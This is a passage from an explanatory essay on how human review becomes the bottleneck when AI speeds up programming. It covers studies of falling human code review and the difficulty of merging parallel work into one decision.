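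Two days after Sumner adopted the new code, Liu (2026) objected that Claude had both written and reviewed it, that no person had read it all, and that tests check only the situations their authors thought of. Sumner says that he read much of the code himself and checked that the reviewing copies were catching errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the new version since June, which is some evidence that it works. Copies of one model are still limited as reviewers, as Liu's objection suggests, because they can divide the reading between them but may well overlook the same mistakes.

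### Where the delay moves

Most programming has no exact specification, and a person usually has to judge the result. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a target of doubling the number of *pull requests* completed per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the program.

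By April 2026, each active developer was producing about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company as a whole was producing 3.1 times as many. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

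Human reviews also became more superficial. The share of pull requests that reviewers commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

He and colleagues also compared pull requests labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Developers got the AI-written ones ready slightly faster, but these took about 20% longer from first human review to completion. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of all pull requests that received a careful human review took more than about 63 hours. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company kept up mainly by sending a smaller share of its pull requests through careful review.

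This closely resembles Amdahl's law, with human judgment as the part that did not get faster. But the study covers only one company, and the developers chose how much to use AI. It also found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, so some of the careful review may have been unnecessary. This measure would miss slower damage, though, such as code that becomes harder to understand.

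*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed pull requests with signs of AI use less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by individual contributor, so it may depend more on who used AI than on the use of AI.

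### Merging the results into one decision

The results of parallel work are easy to merge when helpers can combine them in pairs, as with the shuffled cups, because no helper has to consider more than two at once.

Decisions do not always combine this way. Suppose nine advisers choose between two plans in three groups of three. Two groups prefer plan A by two votes to one, and the third prefers plan B unanimously. If each group reports only its verdict, plan A wins, although five of the nine advisers prefer plan B. The groups can fix this by reporting their vote counts, because here it is easy to see in advance what information the final decision needs.

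It may be unclear which details of a new problem matter until someone has seen the parts together. If 64 threads each design one component of a machine, a short report may leave out that one component overheats its neighbour. The threads could send full reports instead, and a language model could read them all in one pass, but it might confuse components with similar descriptions. A person would have to read the reports one by one. In both cases, the final decision depends on how many parts the decision-maker can relate to one another.
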